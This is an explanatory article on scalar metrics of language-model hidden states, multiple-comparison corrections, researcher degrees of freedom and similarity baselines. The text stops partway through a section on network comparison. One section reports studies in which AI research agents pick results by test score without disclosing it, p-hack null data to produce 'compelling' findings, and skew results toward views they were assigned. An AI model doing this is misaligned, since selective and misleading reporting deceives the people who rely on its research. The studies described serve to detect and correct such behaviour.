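# Scalar metrics of neural network representations and how to tell what they measure

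## What is a scalar metric of a representation, and what does it leave out?

A scalar metric is a rule that turns a neural network's representation, or a set of representations, into one number. A representation is the numbers the network computes from an input on the way to its output. If a language model has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, one pass through a 500-token text produces about 65 million numbers. That is too many to read directly, so researchers often summarize them with a single number, such as an average, a spread, a trend or a score for how smoothly the numbers change.

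People compute such metrics hoping that the number tracks something they care about in the network or its behaviour, such as whether the model's answer is correct or whether it is about to produce harmful text. This is the metric's target property. The rule takes only a few lines of code to write, and the code will return a number for any array, even one filled with noise. Showing that the number tracks the target property is much harder.

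### Layers, tokens and trajectories

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, first replaces each token with a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, $h_t^{\ell}$ for token $t$ and layer $\ell$. Each layer adds to what it receives. In the models that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examines, a layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token by itself. If their outputs are $a^{\ell}$ and $m^{\ell}$, then

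$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}.$$

The hidden states therefore form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. A trajectory is a path through this grid. An across-layer trajectory stays at one token and follows its vector up through the stack; an across-token trajectory stays at one layer and follows the text. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure the size of the steps in both directions:

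$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_{t-1}^{\ell} \rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{\ell} - h_t^{\ell-1} \rVert.$$

The double bars mean the norm, or length, of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Furuya and Tanimura then reduce the grid to one score per answer by averaging the token-to-token steps. At each token, they give the most weight to the layers where the layer-to-layer step is largest.

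Steps across layers and steps across tokens look similar, but only a step across layers corresponds to an operation in the network, since it is exactly what one layer added. Neighbouring tokens' hidden states belong to different words, and the later one is not an updated copy of the earlier one. As a result, according to *Chaos in reason* (2026), a single token's hidden state mostly encodes information local to that token, and the path from token to token fluctuates strongly. Some researchers sample more sparsely. *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps one hidden state per turn of a conversation, taken at the last token of the user's message.

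### Six summaries of a series

Suppose somebody has already reduced the trajectory to an ordinary series of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Six common summaries are:

- the mean, $\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} x_t$
- the standard deviation, $s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$, the typical distance from the mean
- the least-squares slope, $b = \sum_t (t-\bar{t})(x_t-\bar{x}) \,/\, \sum_t (t-\bar{t})^2$, the tilt of the best-fitting straight line
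- the mean absolute step, $\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |x_{t+1}-x_t|$
- the mean absolute second difference, $\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{t=2}^{n-1} |x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}|$, which measures how much each step differs from the one before
- the lag-1 autocorrelation, $r_1 = \sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t+1}-\bar{x}) \,/\, \sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})^2$, which is high when neighbouring values lie on the same side of the mean

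Here they are for four short series.

| Series | Mean | Standard deviation | Slope | Mean step | Second difference | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 1.71 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, 4 | 3.5 | 1.71 | 0.26 | 3 | 6 | −0.76 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 25 | 17.08 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 | 2 | −0.83 |

The top two rows contain the same six numbers in a different order. Their means and standard deviations are equal because neither formula uses the order, but the slope falls from 1 to about 0.26 and the mean step rises from 1 to 3. Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, make the same distinction between the distribution of a series, which ignores time ordering, and the structure that depends on the ordering. A researcher who reports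 only a mean and a spread leaves out all information about the path, including whether the values followed one.

The bottom two rows show a less obvious problem, which is that two correct formulas for smoothness can rank the same sequences in opposite orders. The flicker between 0 and 1 is smoother by mean step, because it moves by 1 at a time while the steep ramp from 0 to 50 moves by 10. The ramp is smoother by second differences, because all its steps are equal. The rankings differ because "smooth" can mean "moves little" or "moves evenly", and those are separate properties.

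Rescaling can also change which series counts as smoother. Henderson and Fulcher z-score every series before computing anything, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that differences in level and scale cannot affect the result. Z-scoring the ramp and the flicker changes their mean steps to 0.59 and 2, respectively. This reverses their order, so the ramp is now the smoother of the two by mean step as well.

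Published metrics vary at least as much. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, include lag-1 autocorrelation as a measure of temporal smoothness, one of many trajectory features they use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the largest jump in a feature's activation between neighbouring tokens and divides it by the change in the hidden state at that step, so that a feature is not penalized for changing when its input changed. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, treat the length of each step between layers as velocity, the change in velocity as acceleration, and the change in acceleration as "jerk", which they use to capture smoothness. In the flicker example, every step has length 1, so velocity is constant and acceleration and jerk are both zero. A path that reverses at every step is therefore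 measured as perfectly smooth. Damirchi and colleagues note that these descriptors are magnitudes and cannot register direction.

Metrics with the same name and purpose can have different formulas. NIST, the US standards institute, says in *Certification Method and Definitions* that the lag-1 autocorrelation "may have several definitions". Chrabąszcz and colleagues use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted by one place. The version in the list above subtracts the overall mean instead of a separate mean for each copy. According to Real Statistics' *autocorrelation function*, the difference is small when the series is long compared with the shift. It is large for the six-point series 1 to 6, which scores 0.5 by the formula above and exactly 1 by Pearson's.

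### From vectors to a series

So far we have taken the series as given. But a hidden state is a vector, so someone has to choose how to reduce its thousands of numbers to one at each step. That choice often matters more than how the series is then summarized.

The norm is the obvious candidate, but it ignores direction, so (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have norm 5 although they point opposite ways. Direction is important in a transformer because most current models rescale a hidden state before each layer reads it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) explains that the next layer's computation therefore depends far more on the vector's direction than on its size. Size still matters a good deal during training, when it damps the corrections that flow backwards through the network. A few entries can also dominate the norm. McClendon and colleagues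 describe coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one, concentrated at a single token. If 4,095 entries have size 1 and one has size 1,000, the norm is about 1,002; without the outlier it is 64. The effect varies by model, and in a small network of their own, removing the largest coordinate changed the overall scale at that token by only about 5%.

A projection keeps some information about direction. It is the dot product $u^{\top}h$ of the hidden state with a chosen reference direction $u$, and it measures how far the hidden state extends along $u$. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, points out that a model scores each candidate next token in the same way, by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's vector. Guda also found, in eighteen models, that hidden states vary mainly in direction.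 However, movement at right angles to $u$ leaves the projection unchanged, and in Guda's results, most of a model's computation lies at a wide angle to the direction of the predicted token.

The reference direction can also come from data. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label, such as whether the model's answer will be harmful. Its output at each token is again a series. Unlike a norm, this series is about the label by construction, but it also depends on the choice of training data and probe design.

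One of those choices is pooling, the way a researcher combines the hidden states of many tokens into one reading. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared three options for predicting harmful answers and scored each by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* that this area is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Averaged over 28 combinations of model and training data, reading the probe at the last token gave 0.72, averaging over tokens gave 0.913, and keeping the maximum gave 0.925.

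Pooling also changes the shape of the series. The probability read from single tokens changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, whereas the running average became smoother and less responsive as the text went on. In a running mean over $t$ tokens, the newest token has a weight of $1/t$, so the series flattens with length whatever the network does, and a smoothness score computed on it partly measures the averaging.

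A scalar metric also depends on the choice of layer and on smaller decisions that papers tend to put in an appendix. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) measures how sharply a model's trajectory turns at the end of a sentence. Before computing the turn at each word, He and colleagues took the last layer, averaged the pieces of any word the model had split, counted punctuation as part of the word it touches, and z-scored every dimension within each story. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) also uses the last layer, but starts its path at the final token of the prompt and takes every generated token as a point. Liang and colleagues use an intermediate layer, the 22nd in one model and the 42nd in another. All these choices are defensible, but they mean that two papers can both report the "curvature of the trajectory" and have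 measured different objects.

### Chance, artefact and wrong interpretation

Suppose a researcher has settled all this, computes the metric on some correct and some incorrect answers, and finds that the averages differ. This finding can mislead in three ways.

The difference may be due to chance, since any two samples of answers will differ a little on any metric. To judge whether the gap is larger than chance would explain, researchers state a null hypothesis, usually that the groups don't differ or that the quantities are unrelated, and compute a p-value. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), written for the American Statistical Association, informally defines this as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value of 0.03 means that if there were no difference, and the model's other assumptions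 held, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in a hundred. It does not mean that the finding has a 3% chance of being false. A p-value also describes only one test, so if someone tries forty metrics and reports the best result, its p-value doesn't account for the other thirty-nine.

A perfectly repeatable difference can still be an artefact of how the data were produced or how the metric works. The cause is often a confounder, a third quantity that affects both the metric and the outcome. Text length is a common one. Liang and colleagues observed that failed conversations run longer because of retries and stalls, and that longer trajectories accumulate more variance whether or not the answer is right. Errors in data preparation can also produce artefacts. Henderson and Fulcher mention ECG200, a standard set of heartbeat recordings in which faulty normalisation lets the sum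 of squares of each series separate the classes perfectly. An elaborate measure of heart rhythm could classify these recordings perfectly just because it is sensitive to their scale.

Some artefacts come from the architecture. Suppose each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector of length 1. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates the norm of the sum. The squared norm is the sum of the $L$ squared lengths plus cross terms that average to zero, so its expected value is $L$ and the norm is roughly $\sqrt{L}$. This is about 2 after four layers and 6 after thirty-six. The norm therefore rises across layers even though each layer only adds a random vector.

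Trained networks show such growth too. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm increases with depth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The growth may be useful, since *LayerRoPE* (2026) presents evidence from 16 models that it encodes a layer's depth. Either way, someone studying one particular answer can expect the norm to rise by default in these models.

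The remaining danger is misinterpreting a metric that tracks something real in the network, but not what its name suggests. A common measure of those outsized coordinates divides the largest entry of a hidden state by the median entry. McClendon and colleagues saw this ratio rise during training while the outlier shrank, because the median was shrinking faster, so the rise could easily be mistaken for a growing outlier.

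A simpler mistake is to read a curvature scale backwards. He et al. define curvature as one minus the cosine of the angle between successive steps, so a high value means a sharp turn. Liang et al. use the cosine itself, so a high value means a straight path. Damirchi et al. also use the cosine, but describe higher values as more abrupt changes of direction, which is the wrong way round for that formula. A significance test cannot catch this error, because the p-value for a cosine is the same whichever way one reads it.

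## How easily does one of many metrics succeed by chance?

Suppose a researcher calls a metric significant when its p-value is at most 0.05. A useless metric then passes 5% of the time and fails 95% of the time. If the researcher tries $m$ useless metrics and the tests are independent, the chance that all of them fail is $0.95^m$, and the chance that at least one passes is whatever remains. For any threshold $\alpha$,

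$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^m.$$

If each metric independently has a 5% chance of succeeding by chance, the probability that at least one does is 23% for five metrics, 40% for ten and 51% for fourteen. For someone who tries forty metrics and reports the best one, it is 87%.

A search can easily involve more than forty tests, because each choice in how to reduce hidden states to a single number multiplies the count. Computing twelve metrics at eight layers, with three ways of combining the tokens (last token, mean, maximum), gives 12 × 8 × 3 = 288 tests. If none of the metrics is related to whether an answer is correct, the expected number of false positives at a significance threshold of 0.05 is 288 × 0.05, or about 14. If the tests are also independent, the chance of getting no false positives is less than one in two million, and about half the time the smallest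 p-value will be below 0.0025, which would look like strong evidence if a paper reported only that result. Running every test with and without z-scoring doubles the number to 576.

### The winner's score

Searching also inflates the score itself. Suppose the data are 15 correct and 15 incorrect answers, and the researcher scores each metric by its AUROC. A useless metric averages 0.5, but with so few answers it will often land some way off. With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect answers and no ties, the standard deviation of its AUROC is

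$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{31}{2700}} \approx 0.107.$$

The scores are roughly normally distributed, and the largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 50 useless metrics therefore has an expected AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.25 × 0.107 = 0.74. If the researcher can also decide afterwards whether high or low values indicate a correct answer, an AUROC of 0.23 counts as 0.77, and the expected best score rises to about 0.77. With 288 independent metrics, the expected best score is about 0.8 even if the researcher chooses the direction in advance.

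An AUROC of 0.74 from one metric chosen in advance would have a p-value of about 0.025. But the best of fifty metrics would often score that high by chance, and if it did, we would expect it to score 0.5 on new answers.

More data lowers the best score that useless metrics reach by chance, but it doesn't make false positives rarer. With 150 correct and 150 incorrect answers, the best of 50 useless metrics averages only about 0.58. The chance that at least one of them passes at the 0.05 level is still 92%, because the score needed for significance falls along with the noise.

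### Four ways to correct

A correction for multiple testing usually controls one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the threshold $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. The probability of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the tests' individual false positive probabilities, which is at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$. This holds whether or not the tests are independent. Multiplying each p-value by $m$ and keeping the old threshold is equivalent. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) multiplies the p-values for ten patient characteristics in a cancer trial by 10, so 0.350 becomes 3.50, which would normally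 be reported as 1.

The correction is severe when $m$ is large. For 288 tests the threshold is 0.00017, and with 15 correct and 15 incorrect answers a metric would need an AUROC of roughly 0.9 to reach it. A very useful metric, with a true AUROC of 0.8, would usually fail.

Holm's procedure controls the same error rate and never accepts fewer metrics than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. To see why the growing limits are safe, suppose $m_0$ of the metrics are useless. When the procedure first accepts a useless metric, at least $m_0$ metrics remain, counting that one, so the limit at that step is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A mistake therefore requires one of the $m_0$ useless metrics to have a p-value of $\alpha/m_0$ or less, and by the Bonferroni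 argument the chance of that is at most $\alpha$.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and declares the $k$ smallest significant. If all $m$ metrics were useless, about $mt$ of them would have p-values below $t$. If $k$ metrics actually do, the share of those that are false is roughly $mt/k$, and keeping this share under $\alpha$ means keeping $t$ under $k\alpha/m$.

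Here is how the three procedures treat the six smallest of ten p-values, with $\alpha$ = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

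Without correction, five metrics are significant. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. The four include the metric with a p-value of 0.016, which misses its own limit but is kept because a larger p-value meets its limit. Some of the four may be false discoveries, and the procedure doesn't indicate which. If every metric is useless, any discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate and Benjamini-Hochberg controls both.

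A permutation test on the maximum takes a different approach and imitates the whole search on data with no signal:

1. Compute all 288 AUROCs and record the best one.
2. Shuffle the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the answers, leaving the hidden states alone.
3. Recompute all 288 AUROCs with the shuffled labels and record the best.
4. Repeat this, say, 999 times, and count how many shuffles produced a best score at least as high as the real one.

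The p-value is one plus that count, divided by one plus the number of shuffles, so 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001. The test controls the family-wise error rate. If the researcher could choose the sign of each metric, the search on each shuffle has to allow the same choice. If several answers come from the same question, they are not independent, so the shuffling also has to preserve that grouping.

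Correlation between metrics affects these methods differently. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, and so do similar formulas. If all 288 tests were copies of one another, the chance of any false positive would be only 5%, but a false positive in one test would appear in all 288, so the average number would still be about 14. A researcher who finds thirty significant results where fourteen were expected may therefore be seeing a single chance result repeated across correlated tests.

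Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when metrics are correlated but become stricter than necessary. Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent tests and for a common form of positive correlation. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence by dividing the limits by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 6.2 for 288 tests. The permutation test accounts for correlation automatically because each shuffle preserves the relations among the metrics. It is usually the best choice for a search over many versions of the same few metrics.

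### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, psychologists put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what the people were feeling (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They then ran a standard analysis, which tests every voxel (a small cube of the image) for a difference between the periods with photographs and the periods of rest.

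The analysis used a threshold of 0.001, much stricter than the usual 0.05, and counted only clusters of at least three voxels. It still found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Controlling either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate left no active voxels, even with the permitted rate relaxed to 0.25.

A strict threshold did not prevent false positives because it was not adjusted for the number of tests. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of 0.001 lets through 130 false positives on average. All the major software packages already included corrections for multiple testing. Even so, Bennett and colleagues found that 26% of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* did not use one, and that only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did.

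*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early transformer language model, after setting all its weights at random, so that the network has learned nothing about language. The experiment averaged the network's hidden states over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then reduced each layer's averages to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. It then correlated every component at every layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a map of them looks like a map of where the network represents sentiment. The experiment deliberately omitted any correction for multiple comparisons. The correlations are individually weak and, according to the paper, are not expected to survive either Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

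Another result from the same random network would remain significant after correction for multiple tests. A simple probe trained on the network's hidden states predicted the sentiment of unseen reviews better than guessing, probably because a random network still passes on some information about which words went in. In a follow-up, probes on a trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly re-initialized copies. Correction cannot help here because the signal is real and the error lies in using guessing as the baseline.

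### How one reported test can hide many

Every correction for multiple tests requires the number of tests, but a paper may report only one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a problem that they argue is more common than deliberately running many tests and keeping the best. A researcher looks at the data, chooses a sensible analysis, and runs it once. If the data had come out differently, another analysis would have seemed just as sensible. The researcher can truthfully report only one test, but the p-value is still wrong because it is calculated as if the same test would have been run on any data.

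For example, a researcher might plot two independent, useless metrics, see that one separates correct from incorrect answers better, and test only that one at the 5% level. The test will be significant whenever either metric would have been, which happens $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, of the time, nearly twice the intended false-positive rate.

Gelman and Loken discuss a study that found women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers replied to criticism that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that many different results would have fitted the hypothesis, including an effect for red alone or pink alone. The study compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, and both studies found significant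 results with the days they chose.

Hypotheses about trajectories are at least as flexible. If correct answers have smoother trajectories, a researcher can say the model was reasoning steadily, and if they have rougher ones, that it was considering alternatives. Either explanation sounds plausible once the result is known. Psychologists call this HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), and it makes a two-sided search look like a confirmed prediction. Gelman and Loken anticipate the reply that "we found what we found". They have some sympathy with it, since a paper should report what the data contained, but a researcher who takes this position has to give up the p-value.

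Listing every test is necessary but may not be enough. Gelman (2016) says in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, a comment on the American Statistical Association's p-value statement, that a valid p-value also requires knowing which analyses the researchers would have done on different data.

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn call such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They simulate 15,000 experiments with no real effect to measure how often these choices produce false positives. Every choice they simulate has a counterpart in work on metrics.

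| Freedom in the simulation | Counterpart for a metric | False positives at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated outcomes, or their average | Two similar metrics, or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first 20 give nothing | Generating more answers if the first batch gives nothing | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or not at all | Controlling for text length or not | 11.7% |
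| Dropping one of three conditions, or none | Dropping one of three tasks, or none | 12.6% |
| All four together | | 60.7% |

Three independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 14.3%, but the rate in the first row is lower because the two outcomes were correlated at 0.5 and the third test used their average. To show that this could happen with real people, Simmons and colleagues used the same freedoms in a study of 20 students and got the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made them almost a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040.

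Selecting and testing on the same data inflates the reported result. If a researcher picks the layer with the highest AUROC and reports that AUROC as the metric's performance, the figure will be too high, because the selection favours layers where noise happened to raise the score. The figure is inflated even if the metric is real and survives correction for multiple comparisons. Bennett and colleagues call this the non-independence error and distinguish it from the multiple comparisons problem. Correction reduces the number of false findings, but it does not shrink the inflated effects that remain. The same inflation affects a study that searches two networks for their best-matching pair of layers and reports how well that pair matches.

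### When AI systems choose the metric

AI systems now do much of this work, so researchers can study how they choose metrics. Two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, could each take a research task from initial plan to finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether these systems report whichever metric makes their results look better.

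The task was to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues invented it so that the systems could not have met it in training. They also invented two metrics. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more credit for sequences with more kinds of shape:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{1}(y_i=\hat{y}_i)}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)},$$

where $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in sequence $S_i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the predicted label $\hat{y}_i$ matches the true label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) does the same with colours. Neither is a better measure of success than the other.

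Luo and colleagues then made two versions of the test set on which SWA and CWA differ. In one, they gave wrong labels to 30% of the sequences with all four shapes, which lowers SWA more. In the other, they did the same to sequences with all four colours, which lowers CWA more. On the second version, a simple baseline classifier had an SWA of 66.6% and a CWA of 61.6%. A system that picks the metric with the higher score should report CWA on the first version and SWA on the second. Each system ran ten times on each version with SWA listed first in the instructions, and ten times with CWA listed first.

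The order of the list mattered more than the scores. With SWA first, Agent Laboratory used only SWA in all 20 runs, whether or not SWA had the higher score. With CWA first, it used both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it used only SWA, and all three were on the version where SWA had the higher score. This is weak evidence that the score influenced the choice, because three such runs scattered at random over the two versions would all land on that one about one time in ten. The AI Scientist v2 used both metrics in about half of its runs. In about 40% it used neither and reported something else, such as the training loss or a metric of its own. Luo and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of deliberate misuse, although the choices were arbitrary.

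Choosing a metric by its place in a list is less harmful than choosing it for its score. However, both systems did select by score later, when deciding which experiments to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave them five candidates ranked by training and validation performance, then reversed the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. This is selection on the test data, and a reader of the finished paper would not see it. An AI reviewer looking for such problems was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% when it also had the code and logs.

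Newer systems have been tested under more pressure. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave coding agents data from a simulated trial of an employment programme that had no effect, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and GPT-6-Luna on 97 of 99 datasets. The data had nine outcomes measured at two dates, and 18 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time. The agents could also choose subgroups and control variables, which is enough to explain the higher figures.

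Some agents noticed the problem and corrected for the tests they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues show that this was not enough, because the agents had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data. Their own remedy requires resetting the agent, which is possible only because it is a program. They rerun it on many random subsets of the data and measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when the result is favourable. Adjusting the p-value for this difference brought the false positive rate down to 5.1%.

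How agents search depends on which model they run on, and findings about it can go out of date in months. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing views on immigration and had each fit 100 statistical models to the same survey data and report one. The agents tended to report results that agreed with their assigned views. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the reports passed a check for serious methodological errors. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but found no trace of it in two newer ones. A model that ignores an assigned opinion can still search for a low p-value, however, since one of the two, GPT-6-Luna, found significance in nearly every empty dataset when asked for something compelling.

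### The case against correction, and the alternatives

The best-known objection to correcting for multiple tests is *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. He points out that the risk of wrongly rejecting any particular true null hypothesis is 5% whether a researcher tests one hypothesis or a billion. Correction lowers that risk, but it also makes researchers miss more real effects. Rothman also rejects the assumption behind correction that chance is the first explanation to consider for any observation, because he thinks science starts by assuming that nature follows regular laws.

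*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. It recommends describing the tests and the reasons for them instead of correcting. Both papers are mistaken, however, in saying that Bonferroni addresses only the hypothesis that every null is true at once, which they consider rarely of interest. Bonferroni controls the family-wise error rate even when only some of the nulls are true, and it allows a conclusion about each hypothesis separately, as Frane explains in a reply to Rothman.

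Rothman's point about individual tests is correct, and it is a good reason to publish all 288 results with their ordinary p-values, so that readers can see that 14 false positives were expected. But it doesn't apply to a researcher who reports only the best result, since that is the test that benefited most from chance. His assumption about nature also suits epidemiology better than it suits metrics. An epidemiologist usually has some reason to suspect an exposure before measuring it, while someone who writes twelve formulas in an afternoon may have no reason to think that any of them relates to correct answers. Chance is then a sensible first explanation.

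Preregistration avoids the question of how many tests to count. The researcher writes down the hypothesis and the full analysis before seeing the data, usually in a public, dated record. For a metric, this would include the formula, layer, pooling rule, expected sign and any rules for excluding answers. In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn mainly asked researchers to disclose details such as every variable they collected. By *False-Positive Citations* (2018), they stressed preregistration in particular.

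Preregistration restricts only what a researcher may present as a test, which answers the usual objection that it hinders exploration. The concern is that nobody can register a metric they have not thought of, and many good ideas come from looking at data. Gunsilius and colleagues make a similar point about coding agents, which are useful partly because they are free to explore. Under preregistration, researchers can still explore as long as they label the results as exploratory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts work meant to generate hypotheses from its demands for formal testing.

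A more serious problem with language models is that a researcher can run the analysis on a released model first and register it afterwards. Preregistration works in a clinical trial because the data do not yet exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration therefore offers no protection for language models, and proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet.

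Holding out data lets a researcher explore more freely. The researcher sets part of the data aside, searches the rest in any way, picks one metric, and tests it once on the held-out part. The p-value is then valid and the AUROC is not inflated, however long the search was. The test uses a smaller sample, but the AUROC required for significance can still be lower than with a correction for multiple tests. With 150 correct and 150 incorrect answers, a single metric chosen in advance is significant at an AUROC of about 0.565 on all the data, or 0.593 on half of it. With a Bonferroni correction for 288 tests, the threshold on all the data is 0.625. The advantage disappears if the search half is too small to identify a good metric, or if the researcher keeps testing metrics on the held-out half until one passes.

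The simulated trials give an idea of how much statistical power is lost by exploring when a real effect exists. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the programme a real effect of 6.2 percentage points on employment, a test of employment fixed in advance detected it in 79% of datasets. The analyses that agents chose after exploring were significant in 68% of fresh datasets on average, although nobody had told the agents which outcome to look at. With the replay correction on the original dataset instead of fresh data, the figure was about 50%. For metrics of language models, fresh data are often easy to get, since a researcher can fix the metric and then have the model answer new questions.

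## What score would a metric give if there were nothing to find?

Fresh data protect a researcher from a lucky search, but they don't reveal the metric's null baseline, which is the score to expect when the property of interest is absent. For an AUROC, the baseline is 0.5. For several popular similarity metrics it isn't 0, though people tend to assume it is. The baseline can also differ from one network to the next, and that difference can be mistaken for a difference in the property being measured. Baselines are best studied for metrics that compare two networks' representations, where they are central to a dispute over whether AI models are coming to represent the world in the same way.

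### Two ways to compare networks

To compare two networks' hidden states, researchers give both networks the same $n$ inputs and measure how similarly the networks arrange them. Comparing the states number by number wouldn't work, because the vectors may have different lengths and the seventh coordinate in one network doesn't correspond to the seventh in the other.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities. For each network, subtract the average vector from all $n$ vectors, then take the dot product of every vector with every other. The result is an $n \times n$ table $K$, whatever the network's width (the number of coordinates in its vectors). CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers:

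$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^A_{ij} K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (K^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two networks' similarity tables are proportional. Rotating or rescaling either network's vectors doesn't change the score. CKA is a global metric because every pair of inputs enters the sum.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local one. For each input $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in network A, $N_A(i)$, and in network B, $N_B(i)$, and average the share that appears in both lists:

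$$\text{mKNN}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

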